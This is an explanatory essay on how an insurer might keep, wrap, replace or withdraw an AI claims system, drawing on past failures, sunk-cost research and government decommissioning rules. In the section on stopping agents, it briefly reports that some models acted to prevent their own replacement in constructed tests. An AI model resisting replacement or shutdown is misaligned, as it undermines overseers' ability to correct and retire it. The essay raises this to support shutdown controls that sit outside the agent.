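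When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg. Because Power Peg had no counter, it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Staff tried to stop this by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Orders with the switch then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

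This was ordinary software, with no trained model and nothing opaque about it. Staff could read every line and still did not find the cause in time. Several features of the case would carry over to the insurer:

- **One signal with two meanings.** The old and new code read the same switch differently. The insurer's payment software reads a confidence score, and a score of 90 from the new system may mean something else.
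- **Stages that tested nothing.** Knight installed the code over several days, but the exchange's programme started on all servers at once. The earlier stages produced no evidence about how the function would behave.
- **An untested return.** Removing the new code did not restore the previous day's situation, because the orders had changed as well.
- **No automatic stop.** The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router. A gate that blocked orders above the limit would have contained the loss without identifying the fault.

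Knight also had a warning. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

### TSB's move in one step

Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved most of its operations from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one built by a sister company. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank's two regulators, calls this a predominantly single and irreversible migration.

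The data arrived intact, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. Worried customers then generated more traffic than some services could handle. According to the Bank of England, TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress and its regulators £48.65 million in fines.

TSB had planned to test the new system with both of its data centres running together, as they would in real use. Shortly before the move, it agreed to test only one. Faults in how the two centres worked together later cut off customers' sessions. The people who made the decision saw it as a technical matter and did not report it to the board as a risk.

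TSB moved some functions early, which led to outages and slow repairs. Managers expected the new system to mature before the main move and did not ask firmly enough whether their supplier was ready. Early stages are useful only if a bad result can delay the next stage. TSB's contract allowed it to stay on Lloyds' systems until 2024, but the bank had chosen an ambitious date for the move and planned backwards from it.

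The law firm Slaughter and May, whose review Tech Monitor quotes, found that TSB had not given enough thought to whether moving largely in one step was the right choice. TSB might have had good reasons to avoid a gradual move, which would have meant keeping accounts consistent across two companies' systems for months and has its own dangers.

### Risks while both systems handle claims

If a burst pipe damages two neighbouring flats, the insurer might pay one owner and refuse the other because their claims were randomly assigned to different systems. The refused customer would have a reasonable complaint. The insurer can reduce such cases by sending all claims from one household or incident, and any later letters about them, to the same system. It can also run both systems on every claim and have staff review any refusal before it goes out if the other system would have paid. Reviewing the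 90 or so clear differences each month takes at most 23 hours, plus time for the undecided cases. However, the trial then no longer shows how customers would react to those refusals.

Two systems that write to the same records can do more damage than either could alone. Suppose a policy has a limit of £10,000 and the insurer has already paid £6,000. Both systems read that figure at the same moment, each approves £3,000 for a different invoice, and the total reaches £12,000. To prevent this, the insurer should let only one system write to a claim at a time and have the payment software recheck the limit just before it releases money. In a shadow run, the new system should have no permission to pay, write or send anything.

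Moving the records to a new database needs similar care. In the sequence Microsoft describes, the new system at first writes every change to both databases while still reading from the old one to check that they match. The new database becomes the official record only after these checks, because a write can succeed in one database and fail in the other.

Access rights tend to double as well. The insurer gives the new system its own bank account and leaves the old system's account in place. If each has a daily cap of £150,000, the possible daily loss is now £300,000. Both systems should pay through one gate with a shared cap. Each should have its own login, so that the log shows which system acted, and each login should expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it.

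The systems can also contaminate each other's answers. If the old system writes a summary into the claim file and the new one reads it, the two will agree more often than they should, and the comparison will miss shared errors. The insurer should give the new system only the documents that the customer sent. Training one system on the other's decisions causes the same problem more slowly, and it is easy to overlook because training on model outputs is common in the industry. OpenAI, for example, tunes its models partly on answers that existing models wrote. The insurer can use the database field that records who decided each claim to leave such decisions out of the training data.

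### Old systems that linger

A fallback gets worse even if nobody touches it. The insurer launches new policies, passwords expire, and the vendor may shut down the model. Power Peg had been unused for nine years when a switch started it again. The insurer should give the old system every policy change that the new one receives, check when the old system's model is due to be shut down, and rehearse switching back to it every few months. The rehearsal should include claims that the new system has half finished, because the old system may not be able to read the new one's notes.

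A more reliable method is to keep sending the old system 5% of claims. If its error rate is 1% and the new one's is 0.7%, this adds one or two errors a month but provides daily evidence that the old system still works. Whether that is worth the extra rent depends on how much returning to the old system would save. The insurer also has to decide in advance which results would trigger a return and who may order it at any hour.

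Some migrations never finish. *Patterns of Legacy Displacement* describes organisations stuck on "a treadmill of half-done legacy replacement efforts". This is likely because the easy claims move first and bring most of the benefit, which leaves less incentive to move the rest. After a year the insurer may have moved 80% of its claims, while the other 20%, mostly injuries and disputes, still need the whole old system, its prompts and the people who understand them. The router that was meant to be temporary has become permanent, and staff have to make each policy change in both systems.

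The insurer can make one manager responsible for finishing the move and give that manager a list of everything that still uses the old system, with a deadline for each item. If injury claims still use the old system at their deadline, the manager should have to move them, pass them to staff, or request an extension and state the cost of running both systems. The insurer might reasonably decide to keep the old system for injury claims permanently. It would then need to budget for auditing and maintaining both systems.

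## Choosing between keeping, wrapping, replacing and retiring

The insurer should choose between its options by estimating what each will cost from now on, including harm to customers, and weighting every possible outcome by its probability. Heath (1995) describes weighing future costs against future benefits, while ignoring past ones, as one of the most basic principles of economics. Money the insurer has already spent and cannot recover is a *sunk cost*. It is the same under every option, so it cannot affect which one is cheapest.

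The estimate should also include the value of being able to reverse the decision. If the insurer can do so after three months, a bad result means three months of errors instead of five years.

### The insurer's figures

Suppose each uncorrected error costs £2,000 on average, counting money wrongly paid, the work of putting it right and harm to the customer. The old system makes 100 errors a month, so keeping it costs £200,000 a month.

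A monitor with human reviewers costs £300,000 to set up. Each month it leaves 44 errors, which cost £2,000 each, and produces 575 flags, which cost £40 each in staff time to review. The monthly cost is therefore 44 × £2,000 + 575 × £40 = £111,000.

Replacing the system costs £1.5 million. The insurer thinks there is a 70% chance that the new system will be wrong on 0.3% of claims, which would cost £60,000 a month. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the system will be wrong on 1.5% of claims, which would cost £300,000 a month.

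| Option | One-off cost | Monthly cost | Total over 24 months | Total over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | None | £200,000 | £4.80m | £12.00m |
| Wrap | £0.3m | £111,000 | £2.96m | £6.96m |
| Replace, no way back | £1.5m | £60,000 or £300,000 | £4.67m | £9.42m |
| Replace, with a way back | £1.5m, plus £0.3m on return | £60,000, or £300,000 for 3 months and then £111,000 | £3.57m | £6.28m |

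In the last row, the insurer returns to the old system after three months if the new one is bad, and puts the monitor around it. Over 60 months, in millions, the expected cost is

0.7 × (1.5 + 60 × 0.06) + 0.3 × (1.5 + 3 × 0.3 + 0.3 + 57 × 0.111) = 6.28

Wrapping is cheapest over two years, and replacing with the option to return to the old system is cheapest over five. Their total costs are equal at about 41 months. Without that option, replacing never becomes as cheap as wrapping, because its expected monthly cost is £132,000.

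The option to return to the old system saves £1.1 million over two years and £3.1 million over five, although the insurer will probably never use it. It is worth so much because the two possible results differ greatly and the insurer cannot tell beforehand which it will get. The option would be worth less if the new system were easier to audit before launch.

These figures leave out the cost of keeping the old system ready for use. Over five years, replacing with the option to switch back beats wrapping by about £680,000. If the insurer keeps the old system ready only for the three trial months, a cost of £227,000 a month would cancel that advantage. If it keeps the old system ready for all five years when the replacement proves good, about £16,000 a month would cancel it.

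A monitor around the new system would do part of the same job as a way back to the old one. If it worked as well there as on the old system, replacing without a way back would cost £6.60 million over five years instead of £9.42 million. Adding a way back would then save another £0.8 million.

The five-year column suits a scoring model that the insurer owns better than it suits a rented language model. Kim cites model lifetimes of 6 to 12 months, so the vendor would probably shut down the old model long before month 60. The insurer would then have to pay for a migration even if it had chosen to keep or wrap the system, and it could no longer return to the old model after the shutdown date.

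### Which inputs change the ranking

The insurer guessed several of these inputs, so it should check how wrong each guess could be before the answer changes. The table compares wrapping the system with replacing it while keeping a way back, and varies one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Over 24 months, replacing wins if it is | Over 60 months, wrapping wins if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an uncorrected error | £2,000 | above £6,300 | below £620 |
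| One-off cost of replacing | £1.5m | below £0.9m | above £2.2m |
| Chance that the new system is good | 70% | above 99% | below 53% |
| Errors a month left by the wrapper | 44 | above 61 | below 36 |
| Time taken to notice a bad replacement | 3 months | no value is enough | above 15 months |

Moderate errors in the estimates are unlikely to change the two-year result, but they could easily change the five-year one. If better reviewing cut the errors that get past the wrapper to 32 a month, wrapping would be cheapest over five years too. Training reviewers is much cheaper than building a new system, so the insurer should try this first. If the insurer couldn't reverse a replacement, the chance of the new system being good would have to exceed 87% for replacing to be cheapest over five years. Keeping the system unwrapped is cheapest over five years only if an error costs less than about £500.

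### Faults that nobody has seen

The comparison uses error rates that experts can measure, so it leaves out rare, serious faults, which are hard to detect in both systems because both are hard to audit. Even if 3,000 expert reviews find no case of a particular fault, it could still occur 10 times a month. If each case were a wrongful refusal of urgent surgery and cost £50,000, the total would be £500,000 a month, more than any monthly cost in the first table. The same upper bound applies to the new system after 3,000 clean reviews, so an insurer that added it to only one system's costs would decide the comparison in favour of the other.

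The old system does have a longer record, with about 240,000 claims decided in two years. If a certain fault always leads to a complaint and nobody has complained, the fault probably affects fewer than one claim in 80,000, or one every eight months. After three months without such a complaint about the new system, we could conclude only that the fault probably affects fewer than about one claim a month.

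This advantage disappears for faults that customers do not notice, such as a wrongful refusal that they accept. It is also weaker if the vendor has since changed the model. A readable replacement depends less on its record, because staff can check its rules before launch.

#### Exchanging known faults for unknown ones

Managers tired of a system's familiar mistakes may underrate how useful it is to know about them. In the earlier example, claims from shared buildings contained 80 of the old system's 100 monthly errors. If there are 1,000 such claims a month and staff decide them all correctly at £40 each, the insurer pays £40,000 for their time and £40,000 for the 20 remaining errors, a total of £80,000. The new system makes 70 errors a month, which cost £140,000. Staff would have to get 30 of the 80 claims that the old system got wrong wrong themselves for the two options to cost the same.

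A company can leave a system too early as well as too late. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester make a similar distinction in product development between persisting with failing projects and abandoning promising ones too early. In two experiments with innovation managers, they found that these past mistakes had different effects on how strongly managers persisted with a later project. An insurer that has just cancelled a replacement too early, or kept a bad system too long, should expect that experience to affect its next choice.

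### When retiring without a successor wins

If the insurer retired the system for all claims, staff would have to decide 10,000 claims a month. At £40 each, this would cost £400,000 a month, twice as much as keeping the system, not counting the cost of staff mistakes.

A small group of difficult claims can give the opposite result. Suppose the system gets 5% of the 500 monthly injury claims wrong, and each error costs £10,000. Staff get 1% wrong, and their time costs £100 per claim.

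- Keeping the system for these claims costs £250,000 a month.
- Wrapping it costs about £114,000, if the monitor and reviewers perform as they do elsewhere and a review also takes £100 of time.
- Leaving the claims to staff costs £100,000, half of it for their time and half for their errors.

A replacement for injury claims alone would spread its development cost over only 500 decisions a month. Retiring is also the best option when nobody needs the output, for example a monthly risk report that no department reads any more. Sometimes the law requires an organisation to stop using a system, whatever the comparison shows.

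### Sunk costs and switching costs

Suppose the insurer paid £2 million for the old system two years ago. Adding this sum to every row of the first table would not change their order. A claims director might still argue that replacing the system would waste £2 million.

The director could reasonably object to the cost of rewriting prompts, retraining reviewers and testing the new model. These are *switching costs*, which the insurer will pay only if it changes systems, so they belong in the £1.5 million. An amount is sunk if it would be the same whatever the insurer chose. A licence fee that it must pay until December under any option is effectively sunk, even though the insurer has not paid it yet. A penalty for ending the contract early is a switching cost. If the insurer could sell the old system's servers for £80,000, that money is not sunk, because keeping the system means giving it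 up.

### Experiments on sunk costs

The experiment closest to the insurer's choice is in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000. A bankrupt competitor then offered them, for $10,000, a press that was 50% faster than their own and cost about half as much to run. When the $200,000 had been spent on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77%) bought the press, but only 43 of 81 (53%) did when it had been spent on a new press of their own. Some who refused explained that they already had a good, expensive press.

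In another experiment, students decided whether to spend money on a plane that radar could not detect, after a competitor had started selling a better one. When students read that their company had already invested $10 million and finished 90% of the work, 41 of 48 (85%) chose to continue. When the plane was only an employee's suggestion and would cost the company's last $1 million of research funds, 10 of 60 (17%) chose to build it.

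That difference of 69 percentage points probably overstates the effect. In the first version, a small sum would finish an expensive plane, while in the second it would buy a whole cheap one. Arkes and Blumer checked for this by raising the price of the suggested plane to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students chose it. But that price was far more than the cost of finishing the half-built plane, so the students had another reason to refuse.

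The experiment with real money found a much smaller effect. A university theatre randomly charged season-ticket buyers the normal price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets each on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test but would not have been in a stricter two-sided test, and the groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

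Prior investment can also bias the estimates used in a comparison. Students who had already invested in the plane put its chance of success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who had not. If the team that proposed the insurer's replacement also estimated the 70% chance that it will be good, the true figure may be lower. A reduction of 7 points would not change the five-year ranking, but one of 18 points would.

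### Escalation of commitment

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a course of action that is failing. Sunk costs are one possible cause. Another is the wish to justify an earlier decision, which Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, examined in a role-playing exercise with 240 business students. It went through these steps:

1. Students read about a company with falling income that could invest more in either its consumer products or its industrial products. Half of them chose between the two, and the others read that somebody else had chosen.
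2. All of them then saw results for the next five years. For half of the students the chosen products had done badly, and for the other half they had done well.
3. The students divided a further $20 million between the two.

Students gave far more to the failing products when they had chosen those products themselves. For the insurer, this suggests that the manager who bought the old system is the wrong person to decide whether to keep it.

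Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) used Staw's materials in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than in the original. People gave more money to the successful products, and whether they had made the first decision themselves made no detectable difference. Personal responsibility explained about 0.0% of the variation in allocations, and the products' earlier results explained 1.6%. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

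Białek and colleagues left out a step that may matter. Staw had also asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing. If people escalate in order to defend a decision, writing down a defence could make them escalate more. In 2025, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* found partial support for Staw.

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined more than three decades of research to compare the proposed causes of escalation and the theories behind them. Their meta-analysis is a better guide to the field than any one experiment, but it predates the failed replication and shares the weaknesses of the studies it combines. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* observes that published experiments show fairly consistently that sunk costs increase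 commitment, but provide little evidence of how large the effect is. The evidence is therefore good enough to justify cheap precautions at the insurer, but not to predict how many months too long the insurer will keep a bad system.

### Escalation in software projects

Using evidence from working projects, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) estimate in *Why Software Projects Escalate* that 30 to 40% of information-system projects escalate to some degree, and that these projects have significantly worse results and keep less closely to budget and schedule. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a project can escalate only once it is in trouble. The performance figures are also based on people's perceptions, not audited accounts.

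Keil and colleagues tested how well four theories separated projects that escalated from those that did not. The best was the *completion effect*, in which people become more determined to finish a project as its end seems nearer. It correctly classified just over 70% of each group. If 35 of 100 projects escalate, a test with that accuracy would flag about 44, of which about 25 would really escalate. Flagged projects would therefore be worth reviewing, but the flag alone would be a poor reason to cancel one.

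These were conventional software projects, and the completion effect may be stronger when a team replaces an AI system. A language model can give impressive answers after a week, so the work looks nearly finished, but the rare errors that determine whether the insurer can use it take months to find. The vendor's next model also gives the team another reason to wait. A manager who has been told three times that the next version will fix the problem should ask what the team has measured since the first time.

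### When continuing is rational

Continuing with a troubled project is not always a mistake. Northcraft (1986) points out that in projects with large initial costs, a small final payment often brings a large return, even if the project as a whole loses money.

For the insurer, for example, replacing with a way back costs £3.57 million over two years and wrapping costs £2.96 million, so it should not start building. But suppose it has already spent £1.2 million on the replacement and needs another £0.3 million to finish. Finishing and using the new system for two years would then cost a further £2.37 million, which is less than wrapping the old one, so the insurer should finish. If the remaining work turned out to cost £1 million, it should stop, even though it had spent the same £1.2 million.

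McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it can be rational to consider sunk costs in a broad range of situations, because past spending may provide information, affect a reputation or leave less money and time for alternatives. These reasons all concern the future, so the insurer can consider them without breaking the rule. For instance, if the insurer spent two years' technology budget on the old system, it may be unable to afford a replacement, however good the long-term return.

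Past spending is most informative when people have forgotten why they spent the money. *Mnemonomics* proposes that a large sunk cost can stand in for lost memories, since somebody must once have had good reasons to invest so much. In its experiment, high sunk costs made participants with full information less eager to finish a project, and made them more eager only when the experimenters limited what they could remember. The insurer's long prompt is similar, because its corrections may still prevent errors even if nobody remembers why they were added. Recording the reason for each correction would be better than guessing its value from the effort spent on it.

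A claims director who cancels a project may also lose standing with colleagues, even if cancelling saves money. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in three experiments with 3,888 people that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment, and that these decision makers tend to deserve it. But the loss of standing falls mainly on the director, while the project's errors harm the insurer and its customers. The board can reduce this conflict by making clear that it will not count a well-reasoned cancellation as a failure.

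### Stopping rules

Before launching its new system, the insurer can write a rule for when it would return to the old one. For example, it might have experts check 1,000 randomly chosen decisions within three months and switch back if they find eight or more errors.

If the new system is wrong on 0.3% of claims, the sample of 1,000 will contain three errors on average, with about a 1% chance of eight or more. If it is wrong on 1.5%, the sample will contain 15 on average, with about a 2% chance of fewer than eight. At £40 each, the reviews cost £40,000, far less than the £1.1 million or more that being able to switch back saves. The true error rate may lie between these two values, but a wrong decision near 0.56% costs little, because at about that rate the new system costs as much as the wrapped old one.

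A single wrongful refusal of urgent surgery should also make the insurer turn back, as in the live trial. The insurer could apply the same approach to development, for example by reviewing the project if its remaining cost passes £0.9 million, the point at which a two-year comparison favours wrapping.

Experiments support rules of this kind, though only in artificial settings. Lee, Keil and Kasi (2012), in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal*, cite earlier research suggesting that people are less willing to escalate after publicly setting a limit on resources. Doerflinger (2017) tested a milder measure, in which participants planned to stop and think at a critical point. This made them less likely to stick to a failing course in all three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two using a task based on poker.

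Doerflinger's approach has an advantage when circumstances change. Suppose six of the eight errors come from one misread invoice layout, which a programmer has already fixed. Returning to the old system would then be a mistake. The insurer could instead have eight errors trigger a meeting within two days, where managers repeat the cost comparison with current figures. Automatic stopping would be reserved for serious harm. But the managers should have to explain in writing why they are departing from the rule, or the meeting will give them an easy way to ignore it.

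### A different person to decide

Companies can also give the decision to someone who did not approve the original purchase. This suggestion follows from Staw's result, so the case for it is weaker if that result does not hold. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation, and records its outcome as mixed.

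Arkes and Blumer's plane experiment suggests that judging a project as an outsider helps partly. When students judged the half-built plane as outsiders rather than as the company's president, the share who wanted to finish it fell from 85% to 64%. That was still far above the 5% of outsiders who would have started the project from nothing. In a similar test about ski trips, whether people had paid with their own money made no significant difference. A new manager may also feel bound by someone else's investment. Białek and colleagues mention research in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because another person had put time and money into it.

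Hiring an economist would probably not stop sunk costs from influencing the decision either. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for. The cheaper trip was the more enjoyable one, but about a third chose the more expensive trip, whether or not they had studied economics. One of the groups had covered sunk costs in class that semester.

Another proposal is to hold managers accountable for how they reach a decision as well as for its result. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several such techniques for reducing escalation. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate the effects of accountability in 2021, first following the original procedure as closely as they could and then trying a stronger version.

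An independent decider costs little, but may know less about the claims system than the person who bought it and may want to replace it to build a reputation. The insurer could have the original buyer supply the facts, someone with no stake in either system estimate the probabilities, and a third person apply the stopping rule. The sample of 1,000 decisions would still matter more than who reads the result, because all three people would be debating the same number.

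## Withdrawing the old system

Once the insurer has moved its last claims to a replacement or back to staff, it still has to withdraw the old system. *Withdrawal* means ending a system's use and dealing with its access rights, data, records and effects on other work. Some organisations plan this for months, while others have to do it quickly because of a court ruling, a regulator, a newspaper story or a vendor's decision.

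### Why organisations abandon systems

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 automated systems that critics wanted withdrawn because of actual or potential harm. They included chatbots, hiring software, facial recognition and programs that allocate public benefits. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40. In most of those cases, the organisation that built or used the system made the decision itself. Withdrawal took much longer, often several years, when a court or regulator had to force it.

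Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six phases. People discover the system or its harm, gather evidence about it, publicise their findings and argue with its owner. The owner or an authority then decides what to do. If they decide to abandon the system, the last phase covers its removal and any redress. A case can skip phases or repeat them.

Publicity often sped up the decision to withdraw a system. Oregon's Department of Human Services halted a four-year pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. Organisations dropped chatbots and other stand-alone products more easily than systems that other work depended on. They were also slower to drop systems used on people who might not know about them. The insurer's customers might not know about its model, since the insurer need not say in a refusal letter that a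 model made the decision.

Outsiders rarely had enough access to test such systems properly. In Missouri, however, legal aid groups and researchers estimated how a proposed algorithm would affect people's home care before the state introduced it. They worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. Critics could run this black-box test with realistic inputs because the state had published its plans early.

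Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented campaigns and counted a system as abandoned if at least one place had stopped using it, so 24 out of 40 isn't a rate of abandonment. Their sample leaves out systems that companies quietly dropped because of cost, poor results or a vendor's shutdown, which may be the usual reasons. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some owners had financial motives they did not mention in public.

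### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas introduced an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many people with chronic disabilities lost hours they depended on. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the system off and return to human assessments. According to Johnson and colleagues, nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had been cut.

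State officials resisted giving the system up, and a state court invalidated it only after three years of work by the people affected, their lawyers and journalists. Courts in Arkansas and Idaho found that such algorithms broke existing laws on due process and on how agencies make rules. These laws govern how officials treat people, so a challenge can succeed without a full audit of the software. Challenges are still expensive. In Idaho, the legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to reach a settlement.

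Arkansas had no fallback ready, so after the ruling officials scrambled to set up a new way of allocating care, which included training human assessors. The state paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of other people with similar cuts to their care received no compensation. The vendor, interRAI, paid nothing towards the settlement and could keep selling its product elsewhere.

The insurer could face a similar problem if a court rejected its refusals. Its contract may let it recover some of the cost from its vendor, but customers will expect the insurer to decide their claims the next morning. It should therefore plan for a sudden withdrawal while the system is still working well.

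### Who can require a withdrawal

Courts can stop a system under general laws, as they did in Arkansas, and so can regulators. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition because of the risks to customers. Under the EU's AI Act, providers who have reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

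The main instruction for US government agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's office. It gave agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as decisions about access to housing, insurance or government services. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any use that doesn't comply.

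An opaque system can comply with the memorandum, M-25-21, because agencies are not required to have access to a model's internals. An agency that can't see the code, model or data may test the system by sending it inputs and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

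Agencies have other ways to keep a system that falls short. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The second ground makes waivers easier to justify for the systems an agency depends on most, although the officer must justify each waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

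FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results in April 2026, after its reporters had contacted 28 agencies:

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to a stage before deployment |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
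| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review |
| State | Listed one high-impact pilot as retired, although a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot tools, as not high-impact |
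| Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

The deadline evidently led to a lot of paperwork and a few withdrawals. Some of the relabelling may have been correct, since an AI office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the agency that wants to keep a system also decides which label it gets. Homeland Security, whose uses include a facial recognition app for law enforcement, had been partly shut down for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse the department, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. FedScoop had reported the previous autumn that agencies' plans differed widely in how they handled high-impact uses.

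Organisations outside government often follow the voluntary risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that it already works almost like a requirement in regulated industries, but that such frameworks cover withdrawal much less than development and use. A large customer can make parts of the NIST framework binding by writing them into a contract. The insurer could do the same with its vendor, for example by requiring it to help with the switch-off and return the insurer's data.

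### Exemptions for systems already in use

M-25-21 covers both new and existing AI. Some other rules exempt systems already in use until somebody changes them significantly. The EU's AI Act largely does this for high-risk systems in use before its requirements for them take effect.

An exemption that ends when a system is significantly changed can reward an organisation for leaving a faulty system alone. Suppose the insurer's old system is exempt, and a £50,000 repair would prevent 10 errors a month. At £2,000 an error, the repair would pay for itself in 2.5 months. But if the repair counts as a significant change, the insurer must also spend £400,000 on tests and documents, and the total of £450,000 would take 22.5 months to recover. If the insurer plans to replace the system in 18 months, it will save money by not repairing it, and the system will make 180 avoidable errors in the meantime.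 Without the exemption, the insurer would have to spend the £400,000 whether or not it made the repair, so the repair would be worthwhile.

Without such exemptions, thousands of organisations might have to test every old system at once. There would be too few people to do the work, and some organisations would switch off useful systems with nothing to replace them. A fixed deadline addresses most of this concern and still ends the advantage of leaving old systems untested. M-25-21 gave agencies a year, which was short for some but similar to the notice OpenAI gave developers before retiring its Assistants API.

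Vought defines a significant change as any update to a system, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that alters its effects enough to make earlier tests or documents misleading. Under that definition, the insurer could not avoid new tests by keeping the same model but using it for injury claims as well as windscreens. M-25-21 requires only a reassessment after such a change, but the definition would also suit a law with an exemption.

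A law that exempts existing systems until they change significantly is harder to apply when the model is rented. If the vendor replaces the model without telling the insurer, the insurer may lose its exemption without knowing. Such a law therefore has to require vendors to announce significant changes.

### Switching a system off

The most detailed public instructions are in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025). They cover retiring a whole system that is in use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* explains that retiring a single model or dataset is a separate activity. The standard lists what government agencies "must" do, but the Digital Transformation Agency's announcement (2025) only encouraged them to begin applying it.

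The order of the work matters, because an early mistake can destroy something that a later step needs. For the insurer, the steps would be roughly these:

1. **Define the scope.** List which parts will end, which the insurer will reuse, and why.
2. **Find dependants.** Identify every report, program and team that uses the system's outputs.
3. **Give notice.** Tell staff, customers with open claims, garages and other partners what will change and when.
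4. **Stop new work.** Send new claims elsewhere, and finish or hand over those in progress.
5. **Stop agents and scheduled jobs.** End anything that could restart the system or act without a person asking.
6. **Revoke access.** Cancel logins, interface keys, payment permissions and the vendor's access to company data.
7. **Archive the records.** Copy decisions and the evidence behind them to a place that doesn't depend on the old system.
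8. **Clear the equipment.** Wipe or reuse servers and storage, then check for anything still trying to reach the system.

The first three steps follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40*, which also suggests reviewing the system's performance for lessons. The agency's *Statement 41* covers the records and the equipment, including cloud services, and no data may be left on that equipment. The other steps complete the sequence for an office system that can make payments.

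#### Dependants that appear once a quarter

Access logs show who reads the old system's scores, but only if they go back far enough. The finance department uses the refusal rate once a quarter, so a single month's log has about a one in three chance of showing that use. Detecting a report that runs once a year would take 12 months of logs. The insurer should keep logs for at least as long as its longest reporting cycle. It should also ask each department, because people copy scores into spreadsheets.

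The insurer can then block everyone's access to the scores for an hour, then a day, then a week, while it can still restore them. If the fraud team reports a problem, the insurer has learned before the switch-off that the team relies on the scores. The block should produce an error message rather than an empty table, since staff might take an empty fraud report to mean that there was no suspected fraud.

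#### Agents and access rights

A withdrawn agent can leave more behind than a system that answers one request at a time. It may still have a job scheduled for next week, notes in its memory, a login to the payment software and an unfinished conversation with a customer. In an addendum on agents, the Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission its data and memory, and remove or reuse its tools, logs and other resources.

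Stopping the jobs before cancelling the logins lets staff see what was still running. If an agent is behaving dangerously, the insurer should cancel its logins first, because that limits the damage at once. Either way, the insurer should carry out both steps from outside the agent, because some models have acted to prevent their own replacement in constructed tests, and a bug can make an ordinary program fail to respond to a stop command.

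Knight Capital's losses came from old code that a reused switch restarted after nine years. The insurer should delete code it no longer needs and never reuse an old login or signal for a new purpose. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) similarly bars agencies from reusing the identifier of a retired AI use in their public inventories.

#### Records for appeals

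A customer may appeal against a refusal a year after the system is withdrawn. By then, the insurer can't query a rented model about the decision, and even while the model was running, a second run might have given a different answer. The insurer therefore has to be able to answer the appeal from the archive alone. For each claim, the archive should hold the documents the model received, the policy, the prompt, the model's version, its answer, and what the gate, monitor and reviewer did. For a points table, the insurer needs only the table and the facts used to calculate the score, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

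Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants agencies to keep compliance records for future audits, but in an addendum it tells them to remove or reuse logs that belong to a single agent. These instructions could conflict if staff followed them in the wrong order, so the insurer should copy those logs to the archive before deleting them from the agent's workspace.

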